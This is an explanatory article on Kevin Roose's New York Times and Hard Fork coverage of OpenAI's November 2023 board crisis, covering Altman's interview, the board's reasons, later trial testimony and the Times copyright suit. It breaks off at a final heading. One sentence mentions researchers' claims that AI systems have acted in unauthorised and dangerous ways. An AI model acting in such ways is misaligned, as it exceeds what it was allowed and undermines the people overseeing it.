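# Kevin Roose's coverage of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

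## The five days at OpenAI and what Roose published about them

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, covered the firing and return of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in November 2023. The board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired Altman on Friday 17 November and agreed to take him back late on the following Tuesday, after nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave. By Wednesday 22 November, Roose had published three articles about the crisis and three episodes of Hard Fork, the weekly Times podcast he presents with Casey Newton, who also writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Roose and Newton also had a long recording of Altman, whom they happened to have interviewed two days before the board fired him.

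### A company under a nonprofit

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, and make sure it benefited everyone. Definitions of AGI vary, and in 2023 many researchers thought it was very distant or impossible, as Read Max's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* pointed out.

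In Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, sent out on the Monday of the crisis, Newton explained why the founders chose a nonprofit. They had considered a government project but saw no feasible way to start one. They had also considered an ordinary venture-backed startup but did not want a single for-profit company to control a superintelligence. They set out to raise $1 billion for the nonprofit.

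Even $1 billion does not go far in training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit that could raise money from investors and give shares to employees, with a cap on profits. Microsoft invested $1 billion soon afterwards and, by Roose's figure, a total of $13 billion by November 2023. In return it got computing business and a licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, but no seat on the board. By the autumn of 2023 a tender offer was under way that would have let employees sell some of their shares to investors at a company valuation above $80 billion.

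The nonprofit's directors controlled all of this, and they owed their duty to the mission, not to the investors. Newton wrote that their job was "explicitly to ignore any concerns about money" in favour of safe development. They could replace the chief executive and, under OpenAI's charter, halt the work on AGI. Less than two months before the crisis, Newton had asked one of them, Helen Toner, on stage at a conference whether she would really halt the work, and she demurred. Altman liked to cite the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, a remark that TIME's *CEO of the Year* (2023) recalled after his return. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, also gave its board unusual latitude, and the Harvard Law Review's survey *Artificial Intelligence* treats both companies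 as ambitious attempts to counterbalance the profit motive.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three of them worked at OpenAI:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist

The other three came from outside:

- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a researcher at the RAND Corporation
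- Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had joined the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2024)

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had left the board in March, and Newton thought it had since tilted away from business interests. His departure also left the three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, with exactly half the votes. They needed the vote of one of Altman's colleagues to remove him, and Sutskever voted with them.

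Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The connection came up constantly that week. Effective altruists were early funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The movement also had little public goodwill, because one of its best-known adherents, Sam Bankman-Fried, had brought down the cryptocurrency exchange FTX a year earlier, losing billions of dollars of its customers' money. Sutskever did not belong to the movement, though Roose thought similar fears had motivated him.

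### From the interview to the agreement

Newton ran into Altman a few days before OpenAI's developer conference that month, and Altman suggested a conversation about AI's long-term future. Roose, Newton and Altman recorded the interview on Wednesday 15 November. Altman talked at length about ChatGPT's success and his plans for the company. Roose wrote afterwards that Altman "betrayed no hint that anything was amiss."

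At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video meeting at the board's request, and the directors fired him during it, according to Brockman. The public announcement gave only one reason, that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and the board therefore had no confidence in him. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running collection of statements and press reports, reproduces the wording. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as an employee. He resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers.

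Staff met the same afternoon, and some asked Sutskever whether this was a coup or a hostile takeover. He told them that the board had done its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Roose reported the exchange in a Times article, based on an account from a person briefed on Sutskever's remarks, and Gruber (2023) quoted the article on his blog on Saturday. Roose also wrote that Altman appeared to have been "blindsided", citing the unreleased interview as part of his evidence. Meanwhile, he and Newton had made their first unscheduled episode, The New York Times' *Emergency Pod* (2023), in which they promised to tell listeners what they knew and "the many things we still don't."

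On Saturday morning, a message to staff attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in communication between him and the board, and ruled out "malfeasance" or anything to do with OpenAI's finances, safety or security practices. The company's roughly 700 employees were struggling to understand what their directors had done, according to Times reporting that the Deccan Herald carried. Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The Wall Street Journal reported that when executives told the directors that their actions could bring about the company's collapse, Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Her reply horrified many people, but it was right on a literal reading of the board's duties.

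On Sunday 19 November Altman came to the office to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. A 5 p.m. deadline passed without a deal. Late that night the directors told employees in a memo that they stood by Altman's removal. Murati had sided openly with Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had argued for slowing AI development. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Accounts differ on the day of the announcement because it was still Sunday night in San Francisco but about 3 a.m. on Monday in New York.

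In his Monday column on the weekend's winners and losers, Roose wrote that the saga was "far from over." To many people, Nadella's announcement looked like the end, and Fortune (2023) reported that day that the saga "seemed to wrap" with it. Although Roose wrote that nobody outside the board yet knew why it had acted, he judged that OpenAI and its investors had lost and that Microsoft and the people who most feared AI had won.

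By then the directors' position was already weakening. About five hours after Nadella's post, Sutskever wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Around the same time, employees published a letter threatening to leave, and perhaps follow Altman to Microsoft, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever signed it too. Newton wrote that more than 95 percent of employees had signed by mid-afternoon. Neither the apology nor the letter appears in Roose's column, so he probably finished it before either was public. Nadella conceded on CNBC that Altman and Brockman had not formally become Microsoft employees, and when the interviewer asked who would be running OpenAI the next day, he laughed because he didn't know.

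Roose and Newton released the interview that same Monday in a long episode, The New York Times' *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (2023), which opened with the two of them discussing the weekend. It replaced their usual Friday show. Some podcast directories date it to 21 November, but Newton wrote in his newsletter on Monday the 20th that it had just been posted. The show notes describe Altman as "the former chief executive of OpenAI", which was out of date in less than two days.

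On Tuesday Altman was bargaining again, this time chiefly with D'Angelo, while Shear was reportedly telling people that he would not stay unless the board could put its reasons in writing. Late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. Altman would return as chief executive, without a seat on the initial board. That board would have three members:

- Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair
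- Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary
- Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the old directors to stay

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. On Wednesday 22 November, Roose and Newton released another short episode, The New York Times' *(Yet Another) Emergency Pod* (2023), about how Altman had got his job back. In his column *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, which Portside reposted, Roose argued that business interests had beaten the people who wanted to restrain AI.

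### The coverage and its standing

| Date (November 2023) | Piece | Form | Chief executive at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 | "Emergency Pod: Sam Altman Is Out at Open AI" | Hard Fork, 21 minutes | Murati (interim) |
| By 18 | Article on the firing and the staff meeting | Times article | Murati (interim) |
| 20 | Winners and losers of the weekend | Times column | Shear (interim) |
| 20 | "Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman" | Hard Fork, just over 90 minutes | Shear (interim) |
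| 22 | "(Yet Another) Emergency Pod: Sam Altman Is Back" | Hard Fork, 14 minutes | Altman (return agreed) |
| 22 | "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now" | Times column | Altman (return agreed) |

The Daily, the Times's main news podcast, rebroadcast the interview on Friday 24 November. In the notes to that episode, *'Hard Fork': An Interview With Sam Altman*, the producers offered the interview as a way to understand how Altman had become "a figure of controversy inside the company he co-founded." That description is odd, because almost the entire staff had just threatened to resign in support of him, and the controversy, as far as anyone could see that week, was mostly between Altman and four directors.

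The three Hard Fork episodes were later a finalist for the Online Journalism Awards in the ongoing audio series category. The awards entry, *Mayhem at OpenAI*, cites the speed of the episodes, the reporting from inside OpenAI and the interview, which it credits with showing how far the firing caught Altman off guard. The entry is advocacy, but its point about the interview seems fair, though Altman, who suspected nothing that Wednesday, could tell listeners very little about why the board would fire him on Friday.

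Most of what Roose produced that week, as a columnist and co-host, was analysis of events as they happened. Some of it drew on his own sources, as with the staff meeting. Other Times reporters, including Cade Metz, Tripp Mickle and Mike Isaac, also covered the story, and Metz was the guest on The Daily's own news episode about the crisis, *Inside the Coup at OpenAI*.

Roose was judging events as they happened, and the judgments in his Monday column held up worst. The column had called Microsoft a winner. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, disputed this and named Roose, arguing that Microsoft had been far better off on Friday morning, when it had most of the upside of OpenAI and could leave any embarrassments to somebody else. Within two days Microsoft had also lost its new research team, because Altman was going back to OpenAI. Roose had also described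 the firing as a victory for the people who feared AI most, but on Wednesday he wrote that they had lost.

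## The interview recorded two days before the firing

The interview with Altman fills most of the long episode that The New York Times released on the Monday of the crisis. Roose and Newton had planned it as a conversation about the year since ChatGPT's launch and where AI was heading. In Platformer, Newton listed their subjects as copyright, open-source development, building AI responsibly and avoiding the worst outcomes. Altman gave a fairly full account of how he thought OpenAI should proceed, much of it about pace.

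### Releasing AI in steps

Altman thought it would be bad to build AGI in secret and then release it to the whole world at once. People and institutions need time to get used to such a technology and decide what they want from it, which is hard to do with a system they have never seen. OpenAI therefore releases successively stronger models, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Altman doubted that explanations could replace these releases, because OpenAI had tried to tell people what was coming and most of them took an interest only when they had a product they could use.

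According to Altman, ChatGPT's launch followed this policy. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it built the chatbot on the weaker GPT-3.5 and held GPT-4 back until March 2023. Altman thought that releasing a chat interface and a much stronger model together would have been too big a jump.

The Atlantic gave a less flattering account of the same launch during the weekend of the firing. It reported, as Platformer relayed, that OpenAI released ChatGPT largely because it feared Anthropic was about to launch its own chatbot. Both accounts can be true, since Altman's explains why OpenAI chose the weaker model and The Atlantic's explains the timing. But the competitive motive is awkward for the policy of releasing in steps, which is meant to give society time. ChatGPT's release sent rivals hurrying after it, which used up some of that time.

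### Rules for the most capable systems

Altman wanted regulation, but only for frontier systems, the most capable models built so far. Two weeks before the interview, President Biden had signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Altman would have preferred a reporting threshold based on what a model can do in tests.

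Regulators can estimate computing power before training starts, and companies can't argue much about the result. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. A threshold based on capabilities avoids that problem, but it requires good tests, which can't produce results until the model exists.

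Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the critics who argued that autumn that OpenAI and other leading labs were playing up the risk of human extinction to win rules that would hobble their rivals. Altman denied this. The scope of the proposed rules gives his denial some support, because they would apply only to frontier systems, binding OpenAI and a handful of similar companies while leaving most start-ups and open-source developers alone. Altman had also called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI existed.

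Neither point fully refutes the charge, because a start-up that caught up with OpenAI would also cross the threshold and face costs that OpenAI could bear more easily.

### Controlling systems smarter than people

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Altman told the hosts that OpenAI could align GPT-4 reasonably well, and better than many people had expected when they saw the toxic output of earlier models. No one knew whether the same methods would work on systems more capable than any human. OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to study this, under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, and had promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

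Altman said the team tried to do work that was already useful but aimed at future systems, and that its first result would come out soon. It came out in December as a paper on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The hosts found it dizzying that people would have to make sure something far cleverer than themselves always acted in their interest. Altman agreed that people would need some help.

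The hosts also asked who should choose a model's values. If alignment means doing what the user wants, an aligned model would also help users with bad intentions. Altman accepted that there would have to be rules, and that a model should do what the user wants only within society's limits. OpenAI was paying outside research teams to study democratic ways of setting those limits.

Altman's own idea, which he admitted was naive, was that hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users might each spend a few hours a year answering questions about how the model should behave by default and where its limits should lie. ChatGPT could point out how an answer would affect other people, and the user could then keep or change it. A later model would learn the collective preferences. Altman granted that asking only users would not be enough, since AI also affects people who don't use it. A more basic problem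 is that whoever writes the questions and decides how to combine conflicting answers keeps much of the power, and that would presumably be OpenAI.

### Whether Altman was an accelerationist

Roose asked Altman whether he was secretly an accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible. By late 2023, part of San Francisco's technology scene had proudly adopted the label and treated caution about AI as an obstacle to progress.

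Altman rejected the "all gas, no brakes" view and doubted that most people who talked that way meant it. But he thought AI was good and wanted to see it built. He conceded that this might make him an accelerationist relative to most people who work on AI, though clearly not relative to those who call themselves accelerationists. He put himself somewhere in the middle, which he thought was the right place for the head of OpenAI. He expected AI to be the most beneficial technology humanity had yet invented, but said it could be disastrous if people handled it carelessly.

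This answer commits Altman to accepting that OpenAI should slow down or hold a model back in some circumstances, since he believes carelessness could bring disaster. He is equally committed to the view that delay does harm, because people go without the benefits in the meantime. Many AI safety researchers would accept both claims and still disagree with him about what to do next.

Altman's answer leaves out nearly everything a worried director would want to know. He did not say what evidence would make him slow down, by how much, or who would decide if he and the board disagreed. Being in the middle is also a poor measure of speed, because if everyone in the field sped up, he could speed up with them and still be in the middle.

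Iterative deployment makes it harder to settle whether Altman was being cautious. He sees releasing a product early as a form of caution, because society learns from it. Someone who thinks each release feeds a race between companies would call the same decision acceleration, even if they agreed with him on every fact about the launch.

Altman's other projects are probably better evidence of his views on the pace of AI development than his description of himself. Newton noted in Platformer that Altman was seeking billions of dollars for a new AI chip company, according to Bloomberg. Such a company might speed up AI development significantly, and Newton saw an obvious conflict between that project and running an organisation meant to promote caution. Someone who wants AI handled carefully could still want to build more chips, but it is an odd project for someone undecided about the pace.

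### The interview in hindsight

Roose and Newton decided to run the full interview, even though Altman had lost his job since they recorded it. This seems right, because if they had kept only the passages that appeared to bear on the firing, Altman would have seemed to be discussing a dispute that nobody had asked him about.

In the discussion that opened the episode, Newton now placed Altman closer to the accelerationists than to the middle. To Roose, Altman sounded like an optimist who had been working for a less optimistic board. The two readings are similar, but Roose's depends on a comparison with the directors, who had said almost nothing in public about their own views. Both hosts were also listening again with the firing in mind, so the passages about speed were bound to stand out.

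Roose drew a more interesting contrast between Altman's and Sutskever's reactions to custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up for a particular purpose without writing code. OpenAI had announced them at its developer conference on 6 November. In the interview, Altman was almost embarrassed at how simple they were, but by the weekend there were reports that they had alarmed Sutskever. Newton wrote in Platformer that their release had "reportedly infuriated" him.

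Altman could have been embarrassed by how little GPTs did while Sutskever was alarmed by where they might lead. Newton described them as a first step toward agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which are a major worry for safety researchers. Fortune (2023) relayed a similar Bloomberg report, in which anonymous sources said that a dispute between the two men over how fast to commercialise AI came to a head at the conference. All of this is second-hand, though, and Sutskever had publicly expressed regret for his part in the firing by the time the episode came out.

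Roose heard no sign in the interview that Altman expected trouble, but we can't judge from that whether the directors had good grounds for firing him. A chief executive would have sounded relaxed whether he had been honest with the board or had misled the directors and didn't know they had noticed.

Altman's views on pace also cannot explain the timing, since the directors had worked with him for years and would already have known his views. Their public complaint was about his candour with them, which a conversation with two journalists could hardly settle. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, dates the board's vote to 16 November, the day after the recording, and attributes it to distrust that had built up earlier.

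### What became of Altman's statements

OpenAI's commitment to superalignment did not last. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was dissolving their team into its wider research. Days later, about six people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of computing power (Fortune, 2024). One said OpenAI had never told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year for four years. That autumn, OpenAI set up a separate mission alignment team to promote its founding mission. It has since disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, Newton reported in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

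Other parts of the interview have dated. ChatGPT carried no ads in 2023, but OpenAI began testing them in early 2026. AI agents that act on the internet were mostly a prospect when Altman discussed them and are now ordinary products. Roose returned to some of the old worries about them in a later episode of *The Daily*, where he explains researchers' claims that AI systems have acted in unauthorised and dangerous ways. Altman's forecast that people would stop talking about AI's unreliability has been wrong so far. Models make far fewer mistakes than they did in 2023, but they still invent facts, and people now rely on them for much more.

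### Copyright and the Times lawsuit

The hosts asked Altman about training on copyrighted work, and he defended the practice. By OpenAI's account, the company was in discussions during 2023 with the Times, which publishes the podcast. On 27 December, six weeks after the interview, the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its journalism to build AI products without permission. OpenAI says it learned of the suit by reading about it in the Times.

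The case turns mainly on fair use, the rule in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the copier took
- the effect on the market for the original

OpenAI argues in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that training is "transformative" because a model learns patterns from text to produce something new, and that the results do not substitute for the originals. The Times replies that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles at scale to build commercial substitutes for them. The dispute over substitution matters because a reader who gets the substance of an article from ChatGPT may have no reason to visit the Times.

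On 4 September 2026 the parties asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the main questions without a trial. OpenAI relied on two 2025 California rulings, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, that found training to be fair use. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times answered that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their work, and that a New York court should instead follow the Supreme Court and its own appeals court. The US Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers.

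Stein is hearing the suit along with about a dozen similar ones, including one the Authors Guild filed two months before Roose and Newton interviewed Altman. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. News publishers and the writers' and actors' unions mostly backed the plaintiffs, while library associations and technology trade groups backed OpenAI and Microsoft. Stein had not ruled on fair use by mid-November, and any part of the Times's case that he does not resolve could go to trial in 2027.

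## How Roose explained the firing and the board's defeat

Apart from the interview, Roose and Newton spent the three episodes mainly on why the directors had fired Altman and whether they could keep him out. Roose explained the firing differently in each episode.

### Three episodes, three explanations

On Friday, Roose doubted that a disagreement about AI safety could be enough to explain the firing. He also told listeners about a rumor that effective altruists had staged a coup, but said he could not confirm it.

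By Monday, Roose thought Times reporting showed that safety was at least part of the reason for the firing, though he still expected a single triggering incident to come out. But in his own column that day, he reported that the directors had told employees on Sunday night that no specific incident had led to the firing and that Altman had simply lost their trust. The column is also inconsistent about the board's motive. Roose wrote that the reason was still unknown, but he also stated as fact that the board had worried Altman was building dangerous systems too fast and had "stopped him."

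On Wednesday Roose pointed to a quarrel over a paper that Toner had co-written for her Georgetown centre in October. She and her co-authors praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman phoned her to complain, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's data collection. According to a Times reconstruction, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Altman then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false." An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

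Roose had found a real grievance, but the paper probably mattered less to the directors than their belief that Altman was playing them off against each other.

### The denials

Two senior people at OpenAI denied that week that safety was the reason for Altman's firing. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote in the Saturday memo that the decision was unrelated to OpenAI's "safety" practices. Shear wrote on Sunday night, in a post that Read Max reproduced, that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different.

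Neither man had taken part in the decision. Shear had just taken the job and was still pressing the directors for their reasons on Tuesday, so he may not have known all of them. Both denials are also narrow, since a director who did not object to OpenAI's safety practices, or to any particular release, could still have thought Altman too untrustworthy to run a company building AGI.

### The evidence on honesty

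Toner gave her reasons for firing Altman in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said he had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. According to Toner, the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

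She and other participants later testified in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described repeated crises arising from Altman's conduct and, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), said the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. Altman testified that he was honest. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but the suit was about OpenAI's shift away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't show whether the directors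 had good grounds for the firing.

Toner and McCauley had an obvious interest in defending a decision that cost them their seats. Sutskever is a more interesting witness because he publicly regretted the firing. Before the vote, he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, using a disappearing email because he feared leaks. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". These details come from the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the record of his questioning by lawyers in October 2025. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

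The memo was long but thinly sourced. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, and never checked it with Lightcap. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

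Murati's own testimony makes up for some of this. Khaleej Times reported in *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) that she said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. She had also written down complaints about him in September 2022, long before anyone needed to justify a firing. But those complaints, described in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), were mostly about constant changes of priority and Altman going around her. Murati called her concerns "completely management related." They show that she found Altman hard to work for, which is a weaker charge than Sutskever's.

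The outside law firm WilmerHale also reviewed the firing for the new board, finishing in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary, in which it said that the firing followed a breakdown of trust, that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause it, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary is fairly good evidence that distrust led to the firing, since OpenAI had little reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence that Altman did nothing serious, because outsiders cannot see what the lawyers found. Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, complained about this secrecy at the trial, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

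### Where safety comes in

Several of the alleged deceptions were about safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

Murati testified about a similar case, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed releases, and she did not believe him. Sutskever described what appears to be the same episode in his memo, involving GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. But he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

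If these accounts are right, the directors' concerns about honesty and safety were hard to separate. The directors met only occasionally and relied on Altman to tell them what the company was doing, so they couldn't oversee safety if they didn't believe him. McCauley made roughly this argument at the trial when she said that the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Sutskever also connected the two, accusing Altman of creating an environment "not conducive" to developing safe AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

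The simpler story, that Altman was releasing products too fast and the directors stopped him, has much less support. The Times reported that some directors worried ChatGPT's success was at odds with safe development. But Shear also said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. It would be strange for a board bent on stopping commercialisation to accept that condition.

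At the end of the week, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity, but a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* reproduces both reports. Toner's testimony that there was no single cause makes it unlikely that a discovery triggered the firing.

### Was it a power struggle?

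The directors and Altman had also been fighting over control, and could not agree on who should fill the board's three empty seats. In October Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight. Two people told the Times that Sutskever then warned directors he might quit, though his lawyer called this "categorically false." Courthouse News reported that Nadella, who could not get specifics from the board, testified that he suspected "jealousies."

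These quarrels help explain the timing, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman long before the October promotion. The struggle also overlaps with the question of honesty, since Altman allegedly lied about McCauley in an attempt to get Toner off the board.

The theory of an effective-altruist coup, which Roose mentioned on Friday, looks even weaker. Only two of the four directors who voted for the firing had known ties to the movement. Sutskever testified that he had not spoken often with either of them in 2023. He thought Toner's paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. The best evidence for the theory is that after the firing, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, which had many links to effective altruism, would have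 taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed those talks, according to Reuters. But a board whose executives were threatening to quit would have needed new leaders whatever its motive for the firing.

The best-supported reason for the firing is that the directors distrusted Altman, and their responsibility for safety made that distrust matter more than it would at an ordinary company. Roose was closer to this explanation on Friday, when he doubted that a safety dispute could be enough reason for the firing, than in his Monday column.

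### What the board could not control

Removing Altman was legally straightforward because the directors voted 4–0 and no shareholder could overrule them. But they could not make employees stay with OpenAI, investors keep funding it, or Microsoft wait, and the company needed the support of all three to keep building large models.

On Monday's episode, Roose said that the board still held the ultimate leverage. Formally it did, because even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were a majority of the remaining four, and nobody could reinstate Altman without their agreement. In return for their agreement, Altman gave up his demand for a board seat and accepted an investigation, and D'Angelo stayed on.

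This leverage depended on the directors being willing to see OpenAI collapse. Murati texted Altman that weekend that they "don't care if everyone quits", and Toner had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. He said he changed sides as a "Hail Mary" to save the company.

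Newton defended the board's mission on Monday's episode, as he also did in Platformer. Because the directors' job was to serve that mission, investors' anger could not prove that they had failed. But ruining OpenAI might not have served the mission either. Roose noted in his column that Altman's team at Microsoft would be free of the nonprofit's control and might move even faster. If the staff followed Altman, the directors would control a company that no longer did much and have no say over the people building the models.

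According to California Insider, Altman later said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. Months before the firing, he had cited this power as a reason to trust OpenAI.

### The staff letter and Microsoft's offer

Murati's name came first on the staff letter, which began with about 500 signatures. By the Times's later count, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed on Monday morning. Field puts the total within days at more than 750, about 97 percent of the company.

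Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. Without it, employees who quit would have had to find new jobs or wait for Altman to start a company. The analysts Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball thought starting one would have set Altman and Brockman back more than a year. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay. Nadella had prepared early. California Insider reported from the trial that Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company by Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing. Nadella said he wanted to stop recruiters from poaching the employees.

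Employees also had money at stake in the tender offer. Patel and Nishball estimated that key people held shares worth more than $10 million each. Bringing Altman back was the obvious way to rescue the sale. Money was probably an important motive, but we can't tell how important, because these employees had also watched the board fire a popular chief executive without explaining why. In their letter, they complained that the process had "jeopardized all of this work."

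### The cost of saying nothing

OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said in public, and they said little more in private. On Friday afternoon they told about 15 executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. When Nadella asked D'Angelo whether anything nefarious had happened, D'Angelo said no and kept to generalities.

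The few specifics that got out did not help the board's case. Sutskever reportedly told staff he had heard from the board that Altman had assigned the same project to two people and had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Staff were baffled that these were reasons to fire a chief executive. Either example might have made sense as part of a long pattern, but the directors never showed staff that there was one.

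The directors also never told staff how much of the case had come from Murati. Toner testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that she seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that the board had not followed a process that could be trusted and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart."

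Roose wrote on Monday that the board "looks silly" for not explaining itself and that employees were unlikely to fall in line until it did. A full explanation might still not have persuaded them, because so much of the memo was second-hand. But some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter if they had known that its first signatory had supplied most of the evidence against Altman.

### Winners, losers and Matthew Prince

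In his Monday column, Roose judged that OpenAI had lost its leaders and its morale and still depended on Microsoft for computing power. Its investors, he wrote, held stakes in a company whose staff were in revolt and could back Altman's new venture only by buying Microsoft shares. Roose was unsure how rivals such as Google and Anthropic would fare, because they might poach OpenAI's researchers but would face a stronger Microsoft.

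Roose called Nadella's offer to Altman "a masterstroke." Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models for now while Altman's team built new ones that Microsoft would own outright. Many people agreed that day. Microsoft's market value had risen by $63 billion since Friday's close, by Jones's (2023) calculation.

Matthew Prince objected that Microsoft had been better off before the firing, partly because its distance from OpenAI had helped it with regulators. He also doubted that the people Microsoft was hiring would stay. He thought OpenAI's independence and clear mission had kept them motivated. The chance that OpenAI's senior staff would still be at Microsoft in three years, he thought, was "asymptotically approaching zero."

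Prince and Roose disagreed partly because they used different starting points. Prince compared Microsoft's position on Monday with its position on Friday morning, before the firing. Roose compared it with Friday night, when Nadella seemed about to lose a crucial ally, and he granted that Nadella would have preferred to see Altman reinstated. Compared with Friday night, the offer was a very good move, and it looks even better as a bargaining tool, since it helped bring about the result Nadella wanted. But Prince was probably right about which arrangement suited Microsoft best. Meyer (2023) argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* that Wednesday's deal was close to the best available, and that deal largely restored the position Prince had described. It also left room for Microsoft to join the board as a nonvoting observer.

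### Two forecasts that failed

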